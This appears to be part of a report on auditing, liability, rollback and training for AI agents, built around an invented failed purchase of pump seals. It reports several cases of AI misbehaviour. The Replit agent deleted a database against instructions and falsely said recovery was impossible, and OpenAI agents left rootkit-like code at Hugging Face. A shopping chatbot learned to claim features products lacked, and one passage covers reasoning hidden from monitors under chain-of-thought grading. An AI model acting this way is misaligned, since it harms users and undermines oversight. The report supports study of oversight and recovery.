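When agents delegate a task through a long chain, the log can miss any of the handovers. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call, but not who started the task or that the system chose the add-on while running. The agent nearest to the harm then appears responsible for a decision made elsewhere. If a log has an independent 95% chance of recording each handover, it will record all of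 a six-handover chain only about 74% of the time. Signed permissions help establish who was allowed to act, but Nian and colleagues consider the problem of determining who caused an outcome largely unsolved.

### Liability after the fact

The party that has to pay is often not the one whose component failed. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger did not have to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. A deployer in this position may try to recover the money from the developer, but to do so it needs evidence that the fault lay in the model and not in the deployer's own instructions or data. Its contract with the developer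 may also limit what it can recover.

Companies have a reason to be careful if they expect to pay damages for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, as many AI developers probably do. It also saves administrative costs, because courts become involved only when harm occurs. Liability works poorly when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it is likely to escape a lawsuit.

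Suppose a company with assets of €10 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing €100 million of damage. A safeguard costing €300,000 would remove the risk. The expected damage is €1 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company can lose at most €10 million, so its own expected loss is only €100,000, and on financial grounds alone it would not buy the safeguard. If victims would win in court only half the time, its expected loss falls to €50,000.

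An audit trail can make it harder for a company to escape a lawsuit. Shavell explains that those who cause harm may escape suit because, among other reasons, evidence becomes stale when harm takes years to appear, and victims cannot establish who caused it. An audit trail does not help if the company has too few assets to pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance or safety rules that apply before the harm occurs could help with that, and Shavell concludes that liability and regulation usually work best together.

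The same advantage gives a company that expects to be sued a reason to keep poor logs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive partly counteracts this incentive. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim and the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer still has.

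## Undoing what the agent did

Establishing who was at fault may settle who pays, but it doesn't remove the 352 of the 400 seals that have not failed yet and are still in the company's pumps. Rollback is easiest when somebody notices the mistake within minutes and its effects have stayed inside the company's own computers, but this mistake went unnoticed for longer and its effects spread beyond those computers.

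A company can respond to a harmful action in four ways, and each leaves something behind.

| Response | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Loading last night's copy of a database | None of today's work, good or bad |
| Reversing one action | Setting a changed price back to its earlier value | Any decision that used the wrong price in the meantime |
| Compensating for an action | Asking for a refund of a payment | Both payments in the accounts, plus fees and lost time |
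| Stopping further harm | Withdrawing the agent's password | All the harm that has already occurred |

Stopping further harm usually comes first because it requires the least knowledge. Staff can withdraw a password before anyone understands what the agent did. But this may interrupt a task halfway, for example after the agent has paid for an order and before it has given the delivery address.

### Undo logs and sagas

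An undo log stores the value that each change replaces. When an agent edits a temperature limit in a database, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the current value, say 120 °C.
2. It writes this value to the log, together with the name of the field.
3. Only then does it write the new value.
4. To undo the work, it goes through the log from the last entry to the first and puts each earlier value back.

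The log entry has to come before the change because otherwise a crash between the two could destroy the only copy of the old value. Entries have to be undone from newest to oldest when a field has changed more than once. If the agent changed the limit from 120 to 150 and then to 140, the log contains the old values 120 and 150. Working backwards ends at 120, the original limit, while working forwards would end at 150.

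Databases routinely use this method to cancel a transaction, a group of changes that should take effect together or not at all. It is less common in other software, partly because programmers have to write a reverse operation for every action. A piece in Salon (2000) estimates that this makes a program at least three times as complex, and gives sending an email as an example of an action that can't be reversed.

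An undo log also can't change anything on a supplier's computer. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a method for databases that companies often use for work that takes a long time or involves several parties. A long transaction ties up resources that other users need, so the method splits it into a sequence of shorter ones that take effect immediately. Each step has a compensating transaction. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps it has already completed.

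The seal purchase could be a saga with four steps:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve €20,000 in the budget | Release the money |
| Order 400 seals | Cancel the order |
| Pay the supplier | Request a refund |
| Book fitters to install the seals | Cancel the booking |

If no fitters are available, the last step fails. The software then requests the refund, then cancels the order, and finally releases the budget. The result is similar to the starting point but not identical. Another department may have given up a purchase while the money was reserved, and the supplier may charge a cancellation fee. A compensating action can also fail, so the software has to be able to repeat it safely. One way is to give each refund request a unique number, so the supplier pays only once even if the request arrives twice.

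Sagas deal with failures that occur during the process, but every step of the real purchase succeeded. The seals began to fail months later, when the supplier would no longer accept a cancellation. The log should therefore record the last date on which each compensating action is possible, so that the company knows how long it has to look for mistakes.

### Later work that depends on the mistake

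Suppose the agent also entered its misread limit of 150 °C in the company's parts catalogue in January, and an engineer discovers this in March. People and software have used the catalogue in the meantime.

| | Action | What it used | What to do in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent enters 150 °C as the seals' limit | The test report | Change the limit to 120 °C |
| 2 | Clerk updates the supplier's phone number | Nothing from action 1 | Keep it |
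| 3 | Engineer chooses the seals for pump 7, which runs at 130 °C | The limit | Choose a different seal |
| 4 | Engineer chooses the seals for pump 9, which runs at 90 °C | The limit | Confirm the choice |
| 5 | Software calculates the spare-parts budget | Both choices | Calculate it again |
| 6 | Company emails the budget to its bank | The budget | Send a correction |

These dependencies form a small graph, in which an arrow means that the later action used something the earlier one produced:

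1 → 3 → 5 → 6

1 → 4 → 5

If the company restored the catalogue and the other files from December, it would lose the new phone number and the valid choice for pump 9, and the bank would still have the wrong budget. If it corrected only the limit, pump 7 would keep an unsuitable seal. Selective recovery follows the arrows from the mistake and repeats only the work that the mistake affected. Action 4 used the wrong limit, but 90 °C is below both the wrong limit and the correct one, so the choice is still valid. The graph is likely to grow with each month of delay, and so is the amount of good work that a full restoration would destroy.

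### Two systems that preserve good work

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe an email server they built to undo an administrator's mistakes without losing later mail. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly, and it deletes genuine messages for two days. Restoring a backup would bring back the old filter but lose two days of mail. Brown and Patterson's system instead rewinds the server's entire storage to a point before the mistake, lets the administrator repair the filter, and then replays the users' requests and the incoming mail on the repaired server.

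The log has to record what users asked for, such as deleting a particular message, because restoring a copy of the resulting mailbox would bring back the filter's errors. It also has to store exact times in place of phrases like "an hour ago", which would mean something different during the replay. Brown and Patterson use the replay code for everyday requests too, so that staff find its faults before an emergency.

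The replay can contradict what people have already seen. For example, a message someone read yesterday may disappear because the corrected filter now rejects it. The system detects such conflicts and compensates in a way that suits the application. For email, this might be a note explaining the change. The prototype slowed the server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of the log.

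Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) describe in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, avoids replaying everything. It takes regular snapshots of a Linux computer's files and records which programs and files affected one another. After an attack, the administrator identifies the action that started it. Retro restores the files that action changed, skips the action, and repeats the later actions whose inputs are now different. For example, an intruder may add an account to the password file, which the computer later reads when a user called Alice logs in. Retro doesn't need to repeat her login, because it depends only on her own line of the file.

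Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two real ones, two they designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Retro repaired six of the ten without help. In two others the user had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two the user had to redo some operations by hand. An earlier system, Taser, wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of legitimate files unless its users gave it a list of exceptions, and those exceptions made it miss parts of attacks. Ten attacks are too few to estimate a success rate for new attacks, but they show that software can separate harmful changes from good work in realistic cases.

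How much Retro slows a computer and how much it logs depend on how busy the computer is. Retro slowed a website for conference submissions by 35% and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day, although a dedicated processor core removed the slowdown. On a computer that compiled software continuously, it increased running time by 89% to 127% and produced 100 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. At the website's rate, eighteen months of logs would fill about 2.2 terabytes. Retro can't undo an attack whose logs it has already deleted, and it is reliable only if the attacker has not altered the logs or the core of the operating system.

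A language model may choose differently on a second run, so a company that re-ran every agent decision since January could replace good choices with worse ones by chance. It should keep each original decision unless the corrected information gives a reason to change it.

### What the log needs for selective recovery

The log most obviously needs to record earlier values, which are enough to reverse a single change. It also has to show what each later step read, so that people can find the change's consequences. Developers often leave this out because reading a value doesn't change anything. Without a record of reads, the company would know in March that engineers had chosen seals for pumps 7 and 9, but not that both choices relied on the catalogue's limit, so it might have to review every choice since January.

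The log must also list effects outside the company's systems, such as emails and payments, with the order number or address needed to follow them up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that recording these effects also helps avoid repeating them. If a company restores an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent has no memory of the payment and may pay again. ACRFence, one of the systems the paper reviews, checks a log of irreversible effects after each restoration to prevent this. Another system sends outside requests through a queue that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice.

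### Undo systems for AI agents

*GoEX* (2024), an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs agents, argues that people can often judge the effects of an action more easily than the code that would produce them. Its runtime therefore lets the agent act first, gives the user a way to reverse the result, and limits the damage where reversal may fail. This is sensible for a calendar entry that the user will look at today, but it helps much less with the seals, because their effects stay invisible for months.

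Later systems differ in how they obtain the reverse actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in computer systems, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. A separate undo agent reverses them if a severity measure shows that the attempted repair made things worse.

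POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. It uses a formal description of how the tools relate to each other to derive a sequence of calls that should restore the earlier state. If it finds no sufficiently good sequence, it rejects the call. Otherwise, it shows the sequence to the person who approves the action, who can then see, for example, that a deletion is reversible only because a backup exists. However, POLAR checks the sequence against the current state and does not simulate the full state after the action, so the sequence may still fail.

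Some systems let an agent abandon a bad approach during a task. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context (the text it is working from) together with its files, because otherwise the agent might rely on a file that no longer exists. It also keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback but must give a concrete reason, which it keeps afterward as a lesson. The request itself can't change any files. These reasons would give an auditor a useful record of what the agent considered a mistake, provided the recorder saves them where the rollback can't erase them.

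Planarian, also covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restores local files from saved copies and uses compensating actions for changes elsewhere. Its developers have tested it in experiments, but it can undo those other changes only if a suitable compensating action exists and succeeds.

Little evidence exists on how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (June 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it classified reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored state was corrupted, or what resources recovery required. The survey predates POLAR and AgentRewind. Until developers publish such figures, a company should test recovery on its own systems by deliberately making harmless mistakes and trying to reverse them.

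### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run software. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version.

The agent was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may mean only that he started the rollback himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. If he had believed it, he might have lost data that were still available, or overwritten them while trying to rebuild the database.

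A company should keep a list of backups and recovery methods where staff can read it without asking the agent. Before declaring data lost, staff should preserve what is left and try to restore a copy on a separate machine.

The rollback could also have destroyed useful material. According to a description quoted in The Stack, a Replit rollback affects the whole development environment, including the user's later edits and the context of the conversation with the agent. An auditor would need that conversation to find out why the agent ignored its instructions, so the company should copy it elsewhere before rolling anything back.

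Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company introduced automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change because a mistake in a test database then leaves the live one intact.

### Why Hugging Face rebuilt its systems

Even a detailed log may not show that a computer is safe to use again. Hugging Face's staff had a log of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but they still had to decide which machines they could trust. The agents had left code from their security tests in many places, and it looked like rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system and give an intruder lasting control.

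Hugging Face disclosed that it rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected passwords and access keys. Rob Lee writes for the training company SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because staff could not tell the test code from real rootkits. The estimate and the explanation come from a post-mortem he co-wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Hugging Face contributed to the post-mortem. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* adds that staff rebuilt a system whenever they were in doubt.

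A clean image is a stored copy of a machine's software from a trusted source. Rebuilding from one requires much less knowledge than selective recovery, because staff don't have to find every change the intruder made, as long as the image is sound and the intruder has no other way back in. Some of the rebuilt machines may have contained nothing worse than leftover test code, but rebuilding them was still reasonable because one overlooked rootkit could have let an intruder undo the whole repair.

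This method works best for machines that contain only software. If a machine also holds the only copy of customers' files, the company has to move those files to the new machine and check them separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) counts immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. In such a system, staff routinely replace machines with fresh copies instead of repairing them, which makes an emergency rebuild much easier.

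### Harm that no one can undo

The main objection to relying on rollback is that it can't undo some of the worst outcomes. A company can't make a stranger forget a medical record, and no compensating action brings back someone who has died in an accident.

Replacing a stolen password comes close to undoing a disclosure, because the old password no longer works. But it does nothing about files the intruder has already copied, and most secrets can't be replaced this way. Course notes from the University of Washington list free credit monitoring after a data breach as an example of compensation. The monitoring may help people notice fraud, but whoever took their data still has it.

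Disclosure is also easy to overlook when a company classifies actions by whether they change anything. An agent that reads a confidential file leaves nothing to restore, but it may have sent the contents to an outside service. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool call include a declaration of what can be reversed, and that the declaration cover disclosure explicitly. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already has labels for read-only and destructive tools. According to the protocol, these labels can be trusted only if their source can, since a malicious tool could be labeled harmless.

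The reply to the objection is that irreversible actions need a check or a delay before they take effect. Suppose a check costs *c*, an action has a probability *p* of being harmful, and *L* is the loss that would remain after the best available recovery. If the check catches every mistake, it is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check costs €5 and the agent makes a mistake in one action out of 1,000. If the mistake is a wrong order that the company can cancel for €200, the expected loss per action is 20 cents, so it is better to let the agent act and correct mistakes later. If a mistake would instead send customer records to the wrong address and cause €500,000 of lasting damage, the expected loss is €500, and the check is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the probability of a mistake, *p*, is often unknown for new tasks. Where people could die, the company also can't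 treat the loss, *L*, as merely the damages it would have to pay.

A delay makes an action reversible for a limited time. A mail server can hold messages for ten minutes, and a database can hide deleted records for thirty days before erasing them. This helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake during the delay. No practical delay would have revealed a problem with seals that fail over eighteen months, so the company needs other safeguards against physical harm, such as a sensor that stops a pump when it leaks.

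### Open orders, installed seals and money paid

Suppose the company has a second, undelivered order for 200 of the same seals. It should try to cancel that order immediately and stop its agents from buying the seals again, even if it doesn't yet know why the seals failed.

Suppose 100 of the 400 installed seals are in pumps that run above 120 °C, and 42 of those have failed, compared with 6 of the 300 in cooler pumps. The failure rate in the cooler pumps is 2%, as the agent predicted. The company should replace the 58 surviving seals in the hot pumps first, whichever explanation is correct. Before leaving the other 294 in place, it should have a laboratory test a few of them, since a changed material might also wear out early at lower temperatures. If the maintenance staff hadn't recorded which seal went into which pump, the company might have to replace all 352.

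The company can't simply return to its previous seals either. The log records which type each pump used, but the supplier may have stopped making that type. Other decisions may depend on the purchase. If a planner scheduled fewer inspections because the agent had forecast a failure rate of 2%, the company has to restore the old schedule for the hot pumps at once, before the new seals arrive.

The company will recover the €20,000 it paid only if the supplier refunds it. The company has a strong claim if the supplier forged the report or changed the material, but probably none if the seals match a genuine report that the agent misread. Even a full refund would not cover the fitters' wages or the pumps' downtime. If a leak has injured a worker, the company can pay for treatment and replace the remaining dangerous seals, but it can't undo the injury.

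## Learning from decisions whose results are now known

The company can also use the file on the pump seals to improve later purchases. It can check how far to trust the agent's forecasts and estimate whether another way of choosing would have worked better. It can also use the results to train an agent, although the model that chose the seals may no longer be in use by then.

### Comparing forecasts with results

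The agent predicted that 2% of the seals would fail, and 12% did. The Brier score turns such comparisons into a number. It is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Each of the 352 surviving seals contributes 0.02² = 0.0004, and each of the 48 failed ones contributes 0.98² = 0.9604. The average is 0.116, which looks good although the forecast was too low by a factor of six. A forecast of 12%, the actual failure rate, would have scored 0.106. When failures are rare, almost any low forecast scores well, so the company should compare the agent's score with the score of a simple alternative, such as the past failure rate of similar parts.

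If an event happens at a true rate *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecast's own error, here 0.10² = 0.01. The second is uncertainty that no forecast of the rate can remove. The expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration and excessive caution both raise the expected score. This property makes the Brier score suitable for training as well as auditing.

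The 400 seals are still only one purchasing decision. To judge the agent, the company needs forecasts from many purchases. In this invented example, the agent gave the probability that more than 5% of the parts would fail:

| Purchase | Forecast | More than 5% failed? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seals | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 |
| Valves | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Gaskets | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
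| Filters | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
| Bearings | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The average is 0.289, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. Without the forecast about the seals it would be 0.136, so one surprise determines whether the agent does better or worse than that baseline. Even when an agent's 5% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about one in twenty of those events will happen.

With several hundred purchases, the company can check calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as forecast. If 24 of 200 purchases with a forecast of 5% went wrong, staff can read the agent's next "5%" as roughly 12% without changing the agent. The calibration error averages such gaps over all forecast levels. A low error is not enough, since an agent that forecast the average failure rate for every supplier would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

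Forecasts help only if the agent acts on them. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), models ran the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down how much it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. A company that checked only the logged forecasts would miss this fault.

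### Estimating the result of a different choice

Calibration doesn't reveal whether another supplier would have been better. A company can sometimes estimate this from old records if the agent chose partly at random. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain the method, whose usual name is inverse propensity scoring. A policy here is a rule that gives each option a probability. The estimated average result of a new policy is

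(1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × *new*(*a*ᵢ) / *old*(*a*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of recorded decisions, *a*ᵢ is the action in decision *i*, and *r*ᵢ is its result. The fraction divides the probability of that action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Actions that the new policy would take more often therefore count for more.

Suppose an agent placed 100 orders, choosing supplier A with a probability of 80% and supplier B with 20%. It chose A 80 times, with 60 successes, and B 20 times, with 18 successes. To estimate the success rate of always choosing B, the company weights each order from A by 0/0.8 = 0 and each order from B by 1/0.2 = 5, which gives 18 × 5 / 100 = 0.9. For always choosing A, the estimate is 60 × (1/0.8) / 100 = 0.75. But the estimate for B depends on only 20 orders, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the company can't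 yet be confident that B is better.

A plain average of B's results also gives 0.9, because the probabilities were the same for every order. The weights matter when the probabilities differ. Bottou and colleagues describe a comparison of two kidney stone treatments, in which surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat.

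| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients | All patients, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% | 83% |
| Less invasive procedure | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% | 78% |

The last column divides each success by the share of patients with stones of that size who received the same treatment. This reverses the ranking, but it corrects only for stone size. The doctors may have had other reasons for their choices that also affected the results. Choosing treatments at random with recorded probabilities removes this doubt, because the draw doesn't depend on anything about the patient.

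The log therefore has to include the probabilities. If an auditor wrongly assumed that the purchasing agent chose each supplier half the time, the estimate for always choosing B would be 18 × 2 / 100 = 0.36 instead of 0.9. If the old model is still available, running it again on the stored documents could give approximate probabilities. It is easier to have the agent list the acceptable suppliers and have a small program draw one and save the probabilities it used.

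No weighting can evaluate an option that the agent never tried. If the agent had no chance of choosing supplier C, the log contains no result from C to weight, and the formula would divide by zero. When an agent always picks the offer it rates highest, weighting therefore cannot evaluate any of the other offers.

Another difficulty with long tasks is that the ratios multiply. If a task involves ten choices, each twice as probable under the new policy as under the old one, the whole task has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A single lucky result could outweigh a thousand ordinary ones. In the simplest case, the old policy picks one of two options at random at each step, and the new policy always picks the first. Only about one recorded task in 1,024 would match the new policy throughout, and the others would have a weight of zero, so an archive of 10,000 tasks would contain about ten useful ones.

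Bottou and colleagues drop the few records with the largest weights and calculate how far this could shift the estimate. If the possible shift is large, collecting more data in the same way helps little, and the company has to try the options it has rarely chosen more often.

The researchers tested the method on Bing, where an ad needed a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, software multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on each of 22 million pages. The researchers used these records to estimate the effect of other minimums. Their estimates closely matched what happened on a separate set of pages with a minimum about 18% lower. The random changes slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

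A purchasing department makes far fewer decisions and waits much longer for results. At twenty orders a month, placing 100 orders takes five months, and the last result arrives eighteen months after that. Random choice is also acceptable only between suppliers the company would be content to use. Even then, the estimate assumes that the suppliers will behave as before, but B might raise its prices once it receives every order.

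### Training models on results that arrive later

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. The score usually arrives at once, for example from a test that runs the model's code. When it arrives later, someone has to store the attempt until then.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that trains AI agents every day on the results of their earlier forecasts. At 20:00, the agents receive about 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. They search the web and give a probability for each question. The system saves their searches and forecasts, looks up the results the next evening, adds a score to each record and trains the models on the scored records. After eight days, three small open models had generally improved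 in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable result at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful data. When results take longer to appear, discarding questions could also distort the training. If the company scored its purchases after six months and discarded those without a result, it would keep the records of seals that failed early and lose nearly all the records of seals that lasted for years.

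The training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a model makes four forecasts of an event that then happens: 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the forecasts score −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, an average of −0.30. Training makes the first two less likely, because they scored below average, and the last two more likely. Over many questions, the effects of luck largely cancel out.

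The standard version of this method also divides each difference from the average by the spread of the four rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that this can make a model overconfident. The division shrinks the large penalty for a confident mistake and magnifies tiny differences between good forecasts. The share of one model's forecasts that were below 10% or above 90% was 39.3% with the division and 7.9% without it. With the division, many forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

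The best version combined seven forecasts for each question. On 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it achieved a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The market's prices were still clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.151.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Future-as-Label*, a later paper from the same company. They trained a model on 5,120 questions using only news published before each forecast. A second model, which could read later news but not the forecasts, determined what had happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model about seven times its size without this training. The company has an interest in good results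 because it offers a platform for generating such training data, but Han and colleagues' independent work points in the same direction.

These delays were short, from a day to several weeks, and in the 2026 paper every event was over before training began. Forecasting is also a favourable case because a forecast doesn't change the weather, so one result can score all four attempts. If an agent makes four attempts at choosing a supplier, the company will carry out only one and learn only that one's result.

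A simulation can supply the missing results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation, before they know how a purchase will turn out. A chatbot trained this way learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues trained another version on ratings given after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model played the customer and gave the ratings for both versions. The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

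| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. Before the result was known, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference.

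Even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated result by describing the product more favourably. But errors in the simulation can still teach bad choices. One that did not model how rubber ages at 130 °C would reward the agent for buying the seals that failed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect.

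### Results that outlive the model

Assigning credit means deciding which earlier steps to encourage or discourage when only the final result is known. The usual training methods apply the same score to everything the model wrote during an attempt. If the seal purchase had 200 steps and one was a misread temperature limit, training on the failure would discourage all 200, including the sensible ones. Such errors average out over thousands of similar attempts, but the company may have only a few dozen. The company can do better by finding the faulty step and correcting only that one.

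Another option is to score an early sign of success, such as wear after one month, instead of waiting for the final result. But when Bansal and colleagues trained a model to restock individual products well, its daily scores rose while its profit over 90 days fell, because the products shared delivery fees and a limited amount of cash. An early measure therefore still needs checking against final results.

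After eighteen months, the company may also have replaced its model several times. The weights from inverse propensity scoring could in principle adapt old records to a new model, but they become unreliable over long tasks. If the new model were 10% less likely than the old one to take each of 200 recorded steps, the record would have a weight of 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion.

Copying successful records has problems too. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to imitate 65,235 tool calls from 44 profitable runs by leading models. They then had it take over 24 archived runs from day 60. It stopped early in 17 of them because of errors such as malformed tool calls, and it never beat the original run. They suggest that the public records lacked the original models' private reasoning, so the new model learned the actions without the reasoning that connected them.

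Training worked better when the model practised from old situations. The simulator restored a morning from an archived run, and the model continued from there four times. Training encouraged the continuations that earned more than the original run had from the same morning. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model switched off the protection of customers against missed deliveries 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three of twelve to one. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance, and the business still lost money. These results come from a company's own simulation, where restoring a morning is much easier than in a real business.

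A company that doesn't train models can keep the failed purchase as a test case for the models that replace the one that made the mistake. It gives each new model the same three test reports and checks whether the model reads the limit as 120 °C. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI did something similar after limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

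The test set should include purchases that went well, because a correction can be too strict. The company might tell its agent to reject any seal whose limit is less than 20 °C above the pump's temperature. This rule would have prevented the failed order, but it might also reject 30 out of 100 purchases that lasted without trouble. The company can find this out in an afternoon by running the new instruction on old files.

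An audit should also check that the agent's behaviour has changed, not just its notes. Bansal and colleagues looked at 323 simulated quarters where customers ordered less after missed deliveries, and found that models wrote down the connection in 69. The models also protected all their customers within three days of writing it down in only 12 of those 69.

### Keeping recorded reasons out of the score

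Scoring an agent's reasoning text along with its actions may remove evidence of bad behaviour without changing the behaviour. Suppose an agent wrote that nobody would check the seals, and a grader penalised that sentence. The agent could avoid the penalty by choosing suitable seals or by leaving the sentence out. If leaving it out is easier, training may teach the agent to do that while still choosing unsuitable seals.

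OpenAI's stated practice is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that its monitors can still detect problems in that reasoning. In May 2026, the company disclosed that it had nevertheless accidentally exposed chains of thought to some automated graders while training released models. Its announcement, which appears in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, describes the amount as limited and reports that OpenAI fixed the affected parts of the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. These findings are reassuring about a small amount of accidental grading, but they provide little evidence about the effect of deliberately penalising misaligned reasoning for a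 long time. OpenAI (2026) also said that it was improving its real-time detection of such grading, which suggests that a written policy alone had not been enough.

Developers can have good reasons to grade the text. When one of the forecasting models that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025 began to mix English with Chinese and produce gibberish, they deducted points for unreadable text and missing explanations. This is probably less risky than penalising admissions, because it doesn't directly reward hiding them, but it can still encourage explanations that merely look good.

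For the seals, the company could score the agent on the purchase and its result, and let only auditors read the chain of thought. If the agent also writes a separate statement of its reasons, the company can score the statement's factual claims by checking them against the stored documents. Even then, if developers keep adjusting the training until worrying reasons disappear from the log, they will also select for a model that doesn't write such reasons down, whether or not it behaves better.

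### Separating learning from blame

People also disclose less when they expect punishment. The maintenance manager may know that the list of pump temperatures was out of date, but is unlikely to volunteer this if they could be fired for it.

Aviation deals with this problem by investigating causes separately from blame. Under *Annex 13* (2024) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and employers can still pursue those matters, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their proceedings to be separate from the investigation. The law article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* argues that investigators have the opportunity to review crucial evidence because they are independent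 and their purpose is to prevent accidents.

The country where the manufacturer assembled the aircraft takes part in the investigation, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains, so people who understand the design, including those at the companies involved, can contribute. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart published by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists the deadlines. A preliminary report with factual information is due within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If the final report takes longer, the investigators publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Other airlines can therefore act on early findings before anyone has settled who should pay.

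The company could divide its work in the same way. One team would interview staff and recommend changes, with a promise that nobody will use the interviews for discipline. Another would pursue the claim against the supplier. Both teams need the agent's log, the test report and the unused seals, so the promise can't cover those. The first team could publish the basic facts within a month, including the batch numbers, so other owners of the same seals can check their pumps.

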